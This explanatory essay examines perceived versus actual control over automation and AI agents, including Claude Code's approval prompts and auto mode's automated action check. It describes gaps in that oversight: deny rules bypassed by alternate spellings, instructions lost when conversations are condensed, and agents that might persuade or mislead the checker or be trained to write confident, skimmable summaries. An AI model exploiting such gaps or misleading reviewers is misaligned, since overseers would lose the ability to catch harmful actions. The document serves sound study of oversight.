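# Perceived control, the adoption of automation, and the oversight of AI agents

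## What perceived control is and how it could affect oversight

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence, correct or stop an automated system. Actual control is how much their intervention would change what the system does, in time to matter. A common claim is that people accept automation more readily when they feel able to step in. This claim matters more now that software acts on people's behalf, because its makers must decide how often to let users intervene, and users must decide how much of that work they want to do.

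Suppose a software developer is using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent has changed a file and is ready to test the result, and a box appears on the screen. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the box shows the command (npm test), a short description ("Run the test suite") and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can answer yes; yes, without being asked again about commands of this kind; yes, with a switch to "auto mode"; or no. The command does not run until the developer answers.

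The box is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. Developers see most such prompts in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, but by late 2026 most sessions no longer began in that mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Auto mode combines auto-approve with an automated action check. Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user about each action. The automated action check is software that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a human approver.

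### Automation, agents and oversight

Automation means giving a machine or program a task that a person did or could do. Autopilots and lifts without attendants are examples. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from older automation because they produce streams of small actions with no obvious point at which a person should step in. Together, these actions may do serious harm even if each one matters little.

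Oversight covers the arrangements by which people or institutions watch, limit, correct or stop an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a deliberate human activity that must be assigned to particular people who are trained for it. The paper defines effectiveness as how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the number of approvals is not evidence of good oversight, because a developer could approve a thousand commands without preventing any harm.

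Actual control is hard to observe because it concerns what would happen if someone intervened. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, consider a supervisor who watches a system closely and rightly leaves it alone. The supervisor has control, because they would have corrected a faulty output, but the day's record looks the same as it would if nobody had been watching.

A good overseer also needs more than the means to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements from earlier research: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see when to intervene), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Causal power is the core of actual control as defined here, but whether a person uses it well depends on the other three. For example,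 a tired developer who does not understand a command can refuse it but will probably let it through.

Psychologists have long distinguished between believing one has control and actually having it. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than 100 terms from the field, and one of its two main distinctions is between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. People have experiences of control when they act and see something happen. Approval prompts often give developers this experience, because they press a key and the command runs, but it may not be a good guide to how much objective control they have.

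### The forms of control

"Control" covers several quite different powers, and it helps to sort them by what the person can do.

| Form of control | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of use | Decides whether to use the system at all | A traveller takes a taxi with a human driver instead of a driverless one |
| Advance limits | Sets rules before the system runs | A firm caps the payments an agent may make |
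| Approval | Allows or refuses each action | A developer answers an approval prompt |
| Adjustment | Changes the output, often within a fixed limit | A manager raises an algorithm's sales forecast |
| Watching and interruption | Follows the system's work and steps in | A driver takes the wheel back from a steering assistant |
| Stop control | Halts the system at once | A trading firm shuts off an automated strategy |
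| Undo or appeal | Reverses or contests the result afterwards | A borrower contests an automated refusal |

Two of these forms overlap with terms the research often uses. Adjustability is permission to change an algorithm's output, and an override is when a person replaces the system's action or output with their own.

Approving a system's actions differs in kind from correcting a system already at work. Baum and Laux describe the approver as a gate, without whom the system produces no output, and the corrector as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They point out that a well-known scale of automation presents this difference as just another step: at level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the person has left the room, the computer does not act at level five, but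 at level six it acts once the time runs out.

One machine can combine several forms of control. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes automatically in an emergency. The braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but the driver may still be able to set its sensitivity beforehand, which is real control even though the driver can't use it at the moment of danger.

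The engineer Thomas Sheridan worked out the general version of this shift decades before AI agents. In what he called supervisory control, a person stops operating a process directly and supervises the automation that operates it. As Baum and colleagues summarise the theory, the supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. More automation leaves less room for monitoring, which people do badly over long periods anyway, so the supervisor's work shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's mail, dozens of items an hour. If the leader reviewed every item, the agent would save little work.

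Different people can hold these powers over the same system. A user may hold all of them. A passenger usually chooses whether to board but has little say after that, while a trained operator, perhaps in a distant control room, watches and can interrupt. Firms tend to hold the power to set limits in advance. Anthropic, for instance, lets an organisation's administrators switch off auto mode in settings that individual developers cannot override. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which a radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, a system designer tracks the tool's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Regulators mostly act indirectly, by requiring others to keep control. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An account of human control therefore needs to specify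 who has it, because a passenger can feel helpless in a vehicle that an operator controls well.

### When belief and fact come apart

Perceived and actual control can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

Perceived and actual control are both high for a driver using ordinary cruise control on an empty road. The driver correctly believes that touching the brake will disengage it.

Both are low for an airline passenger during an automatic landing, who can do nothing about it and knows as much.

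A person can have low perceived control but high actual control. For example, someone who notices a mistake just after sending an email may think it is too late to stop the message, unaware that the mail program holds every message for ten seconds and offers a button to cancel it. Adding a control won't make people trust a system more if they never discover it.

The remaining combination, high perceived and low actual control, worries researchers who study oversight. For example, an office worker may feel warmer after turning up a thermostat that the building's managers disconnected years ago. In a subtler case from software, a developer can write a rule that forbids Claude Code from running any command beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the rule does not match the same operation spelled slightly differently, and that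 such a rule is not a security boundary. Developers who have read the warning can add stronger barriers, but others may believe that the agent cannot publish code when it can. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control" in a related case, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

People can easily mistake having a choice for having control. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) examined the difference in an experiment with almost 500 undergraduates. The students read scenarios in which the aim was to get a short time period by picking one of two to five options. In some scenarios every option led to the same period, so the choice made no difference, while in others the periods differed. The researchers could then compare how much control the students felt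 they had with how much their choice affected the result. They wrote that no earlier study had compared degrees of actual and perceived control in this way, although much has been written about both.

### How researchers measure it

Most studies of perceived control use questionnaires. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. They distinguished control over the process (shaping what the AI produces) from control over outcomes (being able to do more in life because of it). People who felt more able to shape a model's output also perceived more control over their experience with AI and reported larger gains in what they could do. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who get good results from a tool may come to feel in charge of it.

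Questionnaires can also measure the wish for control, which is different from perceived control, since a person may want control badly because they feel they have none. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and rated each task on seven scales from 1 to 5. The wish that the agent ask before acting was strongest for an email to a professor, at 4.65 on average, and trust was lowest for that task, at 3.10. The students did not react the same way to a check of coursework before submission, where a mistake would have had worse consequences but they could verify the answer. The study is small and used a single question per scale, but the pattern is plausible, since nobody can unsend the email.

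The alternative is to watch what people choose when something is at stake. An experimenter can pay participants for accurate forecasts and see whether more of them rely on an algorithm when they are allowed to adjust its output. Researchers can also check usage records to see how many people leave approval prompts switched on.

The two methods can disagree for good reasons. Asking for approval prompts on a questionnaire takes no effort, but at work each prompt takes time, and people's attention declines after enough of them. The same choice can also have different causes. A developer who stays in auto mode may be content with less control or may never have changed the setting. And a choice can show that people value a control without showing what they believe about it. Someone may prefer an adjustable algorithm because they expect to improve on it or because they dislike being shut out.

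Perceived control is also easily confused with "perceived behavioural control", a term from the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which explains what people do by their intentions. Ajzen's term means a person's sense of being able to perform an act. Applied to a coding agent, it concerns whether the developer feels able to install and use the agent. Perceived control, as used here, concerns whether the developer could change or stop what the agent does once it is running. An agent that anyone can start with one click but nobody can interrupt would score high on Ajzen's measure and low on this one. Surveys of technology adoption that find an effect of perceived behavioural control are therefore weak evidence that people want a way to stop an agent.

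### The older idea about risk

The idea that people accept more risk when they choose it or can control it long predates AI agents. Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths through trial and error, so that accident records reveal what the public will accept. Starr's best-known result was that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

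The number has not held up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to Starr's data. Starr had suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of benefit. Otway and Cohen found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, the latter after dropping one of only four data points because its position was arbitrary. The ratio between two such curves is fixed only if they have the same exponent. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, doubling the benefit would cut the ratio about eighteenfold, and at some level of benefit the curves cross. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative and said there were too few points to justify fitting curves at all. They still wrote that personal control over the outcome and the chance to avoid exposure seem to play an important part in whether people accept a risk.

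Starr's categories also combined choosing a risk with controlling it. Paul Slovic and other psychologists separated the two by asking people directly. By the time of Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, lack of control was one of a cluster of qualities they called dread, along with catastrophic and fatal consequences. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the original 1978 survey with 75 Americans, who rated 30 activities and technologies. One question asked how far a person could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence", from 1 (uncontrollable) to 7 (controllable). Participants generally saw voluntary activities as controllable too. Commercial aviation was an exception, since people can choose whether to fly but passengers can't control how carefully the plane is flown. Participants rated it about as voluntary as motor vehicles,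 but gave it only 2.68 for control, against 4.41 for motor vehicles.

Less controllable activities were also more dreaded (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.70). This does not show that giving people control would make them accept more risk, because the comparison is between activities, and nuclear power differs from cycling in many ways besides control. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest. In the repeat, that relationship had almost vanished. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items but, on average, judged the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable.

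### From an offer of control to oversight

For automation, the claim that control wins acceptance is really a chain of several claims, and each can fail separately.

A designer offers some form of control, and the person comes to feel in control. This doesn't happen if they never notice the feature, as with the cancelled email, and people can also feel in control when they have none, as with the thermostat. The feeling then leads the person to adopt the system, though price, usefulness, an employer's orders or a default setting might explain adoption just as well. After adoption, the person grants the system more autonomy. These steps can happen close together. The developer's prompt offers control but also a way to give it up, since two of its four answers reduce the number of later prompts.

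The effect on oversight then depends on whether the developer exercises control in other ways. A developer who chooses auto mode might set careful limits beforehand, read the record of changes afterwards and stay ready to stop the agent. Oversight would then have changed form, and may even have improved. Or the developer might do none of this and still feel in control because they could turn the prompts back on at any time.

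## Two views on whether the demand for control produces real oversight

A developer who turns off approval prompts still depends on whatever other controls the agent's maker has built. Makers build what sells, so those controls depend on what customers will accept when they ask for control. Some writers expect customers to get controls that work, because products that keep going wrong lose business. Others think people can judge whether they feel in control far more easily than whether they are, so makers can satisfy them by making them feel in control.

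### Customers who won't hand over control

The case for optimism starts with the difficulty of selling AI agents. *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026) is a guide for companies by a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school and the newsletter Science Says. It treats the main barriers to using agents as psychological. It draws on behavioural research and on interviews with business leaders whose companies together employ more than 700,000 people.

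The guide identifies three "frictions". Perceived competence is the user's belief that the agent can do the job, whatever its real ability. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the agent despite uncertainty. Delegation of control is how much autonomy the user will grant. A user can feel one of these frictions without the others. Science Says announced the guide with the example of an agent that books a whole weekend in Rome, including flights, hotel and restaurants. A traveller might think the agent is competent and honest but still want to pick the hotel.

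Concerns about control, such as the worry that nobody can audit what the agent did, made up 26% of the weight of the decision to adopt AI, according to Wharton. That is a large share for one kind of worry, but an agent's maker can't tell from it whether customers need an audit that works or only need to believe they could carry one out.

The guide advises makers to aim for moderate autonomy. Agents should ask for approval, and makers should show users where they can edit, pause, stop or reverse what the agent does. A maker who follows this advice honestly has to build those controls. Makers also have a strong reason to do so. Stefano Puntoni, the marketing professor who co-directs the Wharton group, says agents struggle to deliver real value until people let them see sensitive files and make payments.

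The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader economic argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because of market forces. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write.

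Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed reliably on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything more serious to do. They accept that firms will always be tempted to automate tasks from end to end, which makes the work harder to follow and control, but they expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check.

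They do not expect the market to manage alone. They say regulation "can and should" strengthen both organisations' ability to keep people in control and their need to do so. They point out that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies in those industries could push the costs of poor safety onto other people, and customers and workers struggled to judge safety. In their account, the race ends once regulators make companies bear those costs, through inspections and standards, liability for harm, or labels and certificates that inform buyers about safety.

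Narayanan and Kapoor also have little faith in approval prompts. They define "human-in-the-loop control" as a person reviewing and approving every action, and they call it an extreme form of oversight. They argue that in most settings it removes so much of the benefit of automation that the person ends up approving actions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. The opposite extreme is to rely entirely on alignment, which means training the AI itself to act as people intend. They think this also has only a limited role.

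Most of the controls they recommend lie between these extremes. Auditors can assess a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, while a circuit breaker halts it when some measure passes a set threshold. "Least privilege" means giving a system only the access its task requires, as when an office gives its purchasing agent a payment card with a low limit. Designers can make actions reversible and have the agent refer uncertain or risky decisions to a person. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits on an AI system should mostly lie outside it, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design, and that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

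Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety helps companies succeed comes from driverless cars. Waymo, which deployed cautiously, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless unit. Tesla had also been aggressive, but when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, it was unclear how much this would hurt the company. They think the link between safety and success is causal. That is plausible, but four companies are a very small sample. Because a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, the case is also better evidence that markets reward safety under regulation than that they do so on their own.

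### Control that people feel but cannot use

A customer can find an approval prompt within minutes of opening a product, but finding out whether approvals prevent harm takes much longer because serious mistakes are rare. A company that wants more users may therefore gain more by improving how the product feels than by making approvals better at preventing harm.

Some of Wharton's advice would do this. One recommendation is to create a sense of ownership, for example by having users name their agent, which the guide credits with raising adoption by up to 20%. Naming an agent doesn't give anyone more power to stop it. Another is to use "workflow pressure", such as drawing attention to full inboxes and approaching deadlines. People under that pressure have good reason to hand work over, but they are also in a poor position to check it. The guide also advises makers to be open about where their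 agents fail and to keep users attentive when the stakes are high, which should both improve actual control. But makers can't tell from adoption alone which recommendations improved control.

The Wharton group notes this difficulty in its summary of a webinar on the guide, *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn't Technology — It's Psychology* (2026). The summary recommends agents that check in at meaningful points so that users feel they are "still in the driver's seat". It then describes research by Wharton colleagues finding that as an agent becomes more accurate, people have less incentive to verify its work and real vigilance becomes more expensive to maintain. If so, a better agent could increase adoption while weakening oversight, even if no one intends to mislead the user.

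Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes the most developed case against relying on human overseers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the decisions of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

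Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests the opposite. To do the job, an official has to recognise which recommendations are wrong and reject only those. People often accept poor advice and override good advice, and the right to override doesn't give them the ability to tell the two apart. Working conditions make this worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025) reported for the University of Michigan.

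The second objection is that if the overseer can't catch the algorithm's mistakes, the policy makes the algorithm easier to defend without reducing the danger. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. This legitimises a flawed tool and lets officials and vendors avoid responsibility for choosing or building it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, partly because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court let judges keep using such scores, but required written warnings about their limitations and relied on judges to use their discretion. The decision did nothing to make the score more accurate. Green also cites Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. The police chief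 blamed sloppy detective work. Because people were supposed to check the match, the police could blame them for the arrest instead of questioning the use of the software.

Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

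One reply to Green is that better training and clearer explanations could turn officials into good overseers. Perhaps they could, but there may be a limit to how well anyone can do this work, and under Green's scheme the agency would have to demonstrate the improvement before relying on it. A harder problem is that when the public rejects an algorithm, the decision usually goes back to officials working without it, who also make mistakes, so a fair review would have to compare the two. The proposal is also slow, and it suits a government department much better than a person choosing an email assistant.

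### Who takes the blame

Even if human oversight often fails, an organisation may keep paying for it because the overseer is useful after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. Elish adds that this can happen unintentionally as well as by design.

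One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded there was too much water in the system. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

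Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made a disastrous mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. The operators also had real control, because their intervention changed what the system did, and the plant might have recovered on its own if they had not intervened. They lacked the information to use that control well, so a more powerful override would not have helped them.

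Formal rules can have the same effect as headlines. Elish points out that American aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though software does most of the flying and control has spread across many people and machines.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who may have been watching a video. Elish doesn't excuse the driver but questions whether people can do the job, which meant watching a car that usually drove itself and taking over without warning.

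This crash supports both arguments. Elish sees the driver as a likely crumple zone, while Narayanan and Kapoor count Uber among the firms that suffered for poor safety, because it later had to sell its self-driving business. Both can be right, since blame can fall on an employee first and the company can still lose customers, investors or permission to operate. The crumple zone weakens a company's incentive to build real controls, but it doesn't always remove it.

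Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the machine. Its operators could tell something was wrong only when patients reported pain. Nearly two years passed before the accidents became public, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely just after a well-publicised accident. They also seem more likely when the operator appears to have been able to act. An approval prompt easily creates that appearance because it records that a particular person said yes.

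The consultancy McKinsey's *How to close the agentic adoption gap* describes a "fear of accountability without control" that makes staff reluctant to rely on agents, and calls the fear rational. This gives the optimists some support, because people who expect to be blamed have more reason than most to insist on controls that work, provided they can refuse to use the agent without them.

### Rivals who check less

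Even buyers who want real control, and can tell it from the appearance of control, may be unable to afford it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI, as machines become more competitive than people in one role after another.

On oversight, the argument is that AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and much else, so firms gain by handing over authority to them. Firms that keep strict human oversight are slower and have higher costs, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Managers who resist eventually lose their place to managers who don't. Trying harder to oversee the AI may not help, because its work could be too fast, large and complex for people to follow closely. The argument doesn't depend on anyone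 being mistaken about how much control they have.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They also expect constant human approval to lose to less safe competitors, but they think less burdensome forms of control will replace it, with regulators stepping in where those fall short. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulators will keep up. They note that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI, so existing rules may push firms towards automation. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that profit influencing governments and public opinion. If that happens on a large scale, governments may never adopt the kind of regulation that ended earlier races to the bottom.

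The disagreement depends on how much of the loss from an agent's errors falls on the firm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a firm's agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and one of them is badly wrong and costs $20,000. Staff can review every payment for $10,000 a month. If they catch 80% of the bad payments, they prevent an average loss of $16,000 a month, and a firm that bears the whole loss should keep them. Now suppose that half of each loss falls on the firm's customers. The reviews then save the firm only $8,000 a month, so it gains $2,000 a month by stopping them, but the firm and its customers together lose $6,000 a month.

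The same thing happens if the firm bears the whole loss but its bored reviewers catch only 40% of the errors. An automated check with the same catch rate, at $100 a month, would save the firm $7,900 after costs, compared with $6,000 for attentive staff, but it would let through three times as many bad payments as they would. Competition can therefore lead firms to weaken their checks without abandoning them, and how much oversight survives depends on the price of the alternatives and on who pays for mistakes.

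Kulveit and colleagues argue from theory and do not measure what has happened to firms that dropped human review. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people across most of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. But the point about oversight requires only that an agent be good enough at one kind of work for a careful firm's human checks to cost more than they save.

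### When buyers can check, and when they pay

A firm can easily test some controls before buying an agent, for example by trying to make it exceed its spending limit or by pressing the stop control halfway through a task. It is much harder to find out whether staff would notice a problem in time to stop the agent, because that depends heavily on who will use it and how busy they will be. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats timely intervention as a separate component of effective oversight, alongside control of the agent's behaviour.

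A large company could measure whether its reviewers provide real oversight by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. Few individuals could run the same test on an assistant that reads their email, so they may be unable to tell a well-made approval prompt from a useless one.

The task matters as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and how far they can undo its effects. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, so the person delegating it needs little trust in the agent. Open-ended research is hard to verify and calls for a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Drafting an email is reversible, while sending it, making a trade or deleting a database is not. The paper suggests that monitoring an AI on some high-stakes work could cost more than employing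 a person. In those cases the demand for control would prevent automation, which the optimists should also expect of careful buyers.

Buyers who can't inspect a control in advance may still learn from failures, but only if they see the failures and bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they contrast transport with social media. The harm from a crash is fairly easy to trace to a product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. The harms of recommendation algorithms are much harder to attribute, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on such algorithms more. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed in that case and that regulators were slow.

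Green's examples are further still from a working market. When a court uses a faulty risk score, the defendant serves any extra months in prison and cannot choose another court. So Green's evidence does little to refute the claim that businesses will demand good controls on agents that spend the businesses' money. Equally, the success of a careful driverless taxi company is no reason to expect good oversight of sentencing. Coding agents fall between these cases. A developer whose agent breaks a program will usually find out soon and have to repair it, but if the agent leaks customers' data, the customers bear much of the harm and the developer may never find out.

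### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- **Do people respond to real control or to the offer of it?** If a control that does nothing wins as many users as one that works, demand alone gives makers little reason to build the working kind.
- **Does the wish for control last?** Customers can't keep up the pressure on makers if they stop caring once an agent has worked well for a few months.
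- **How many harmful actions do human approvers stop?** Green expects few. A high catch rate under ordinary working conditions would undermine the claim that such oversight mainly provides reassurance.
- **Do firms that drop human checks gain ground after paying for their accidents?** Kulveit and colleagues expect them to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of firms that drop constant approval, but think that firms with poor control overall will lose.
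- **Who pays when control fails?** Makers and buyers have much less reason to want working controls if the losses fall on customers, members of the public or the employee who clicked "yes".

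## Two views on what should replace constant human approval

Few people now defend asking a person to approve everything an agent does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the person to end up approving without scrutiny, and makers of agents have reached a similar conclusion from their own records. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic thinks many users were clicking by reflex. This decline in attention after many prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

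Anthropic has handed routine approvals to software and kept human review for plans, exceptions and finished work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They instead want makers and employers to redesign the work so that people can oversee it properly.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action the agent proposes in a fixed series of steps, stopping at the first step that decides whether the action can run. Anthropic gives the order of the steps in its documentation.

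Claude Code checks the developer's own rules first. If a rule allows an action, forbids it or requires a prompt for approval, Claude Code normally applies the rule at once. But while auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest permissions. For example, many developers had written rules that let the agent run any Python program. Since a Python program can do almost anything, those rules would have let the riskiest commands skip the automated check. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the test suite, stay in force.

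Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this is because developers can review the edits later in version control, the software that records every change to a project.

The automated action check, a second AI model, reviews almost everything else, including most typed commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project folder. It first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, which is instructed to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. When Anthropic tried this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it also let a few more dangerous actions through.

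The check has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than deciding whether the action is dangerous. In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent finds the branches on a shared server and tries to delete them. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

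The model bases that decision on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations of its actions so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to make a bad decision. But if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the model can't determine without the explanations whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Users can't change these thresholds. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode back on, so manual approval may last for only one prompt. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the agent continues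 without taking the blocked action.

Users can also set limits in ordinary words. If a developer tells the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, the check will block publishing, even if the agent concludes that the review is finished. But the check finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. The developer would then still think the limit was in place. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a formal rule instead.

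### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a middle option between approving every action and switching off all checks. Anthropic still recommended running it in an isolated environment to limit the damage a mistake could do outside it.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) confirmed the change on the day in *PSA*, an article for the technology site 9to5Mac. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan got more time, and their sessions still began with manual approval according to a September version of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The same page did not require isolation for auto mode, but it recommended a sandbox or container as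 an extra layer of defence.

By late November, the new default covered every plan, except that organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still started in Manual mode. In October, Anthropic had also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Approval by software has therefore spread from programmers, many of whom can read the commands an agent runs, to people who may not be able to.

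Anthropic mainly argues that the check is safer than prompts as people actually use them. In its tests, the check stopped a far larger share of dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Many users had also already given up on prompts, and in mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode added oversight for those users. But the company wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action themselves.

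Anthropic is similarly cautious, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users can do this while staying in auto mode by writing a rule that forces a prompt for a particular kind of command. But they have to anticipate which commands need a rule, because auto mode won't necessarily stop at every change they would have considered high-stakes.

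People still make some decisions in this arrangement, and they seem to take the larger ones more seriously. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This fits the idea that people pay attention to questions that are rare and easy to understand. But some of the rejected plans were probably just being edited, since a user might choose "No, keep planning" to request a small improvement. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans users approved.

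Other people review an agent's work only at the end. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight in auto mode and leave finished code changes for staff to review in the morning. The staff judge these changes without having watched the agents work.

### Making people better overseers

Mitchell and colleagues begin with the developer, who is trying to get work done with an agent and is also responsible for overseeing it. To oversee it, developers have to keep the plan in mind, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than they can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

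They argue that this gets worse with time because people who do less of a task themselves get less practice at noticing when it has gone wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Beginners who learn a job with an agent may never develop the skill.

Training could make the problem worse. Makers often improve AI systems using signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a maker who counts approval as success will train the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, and it could happen even if no maker wants inattentive users.

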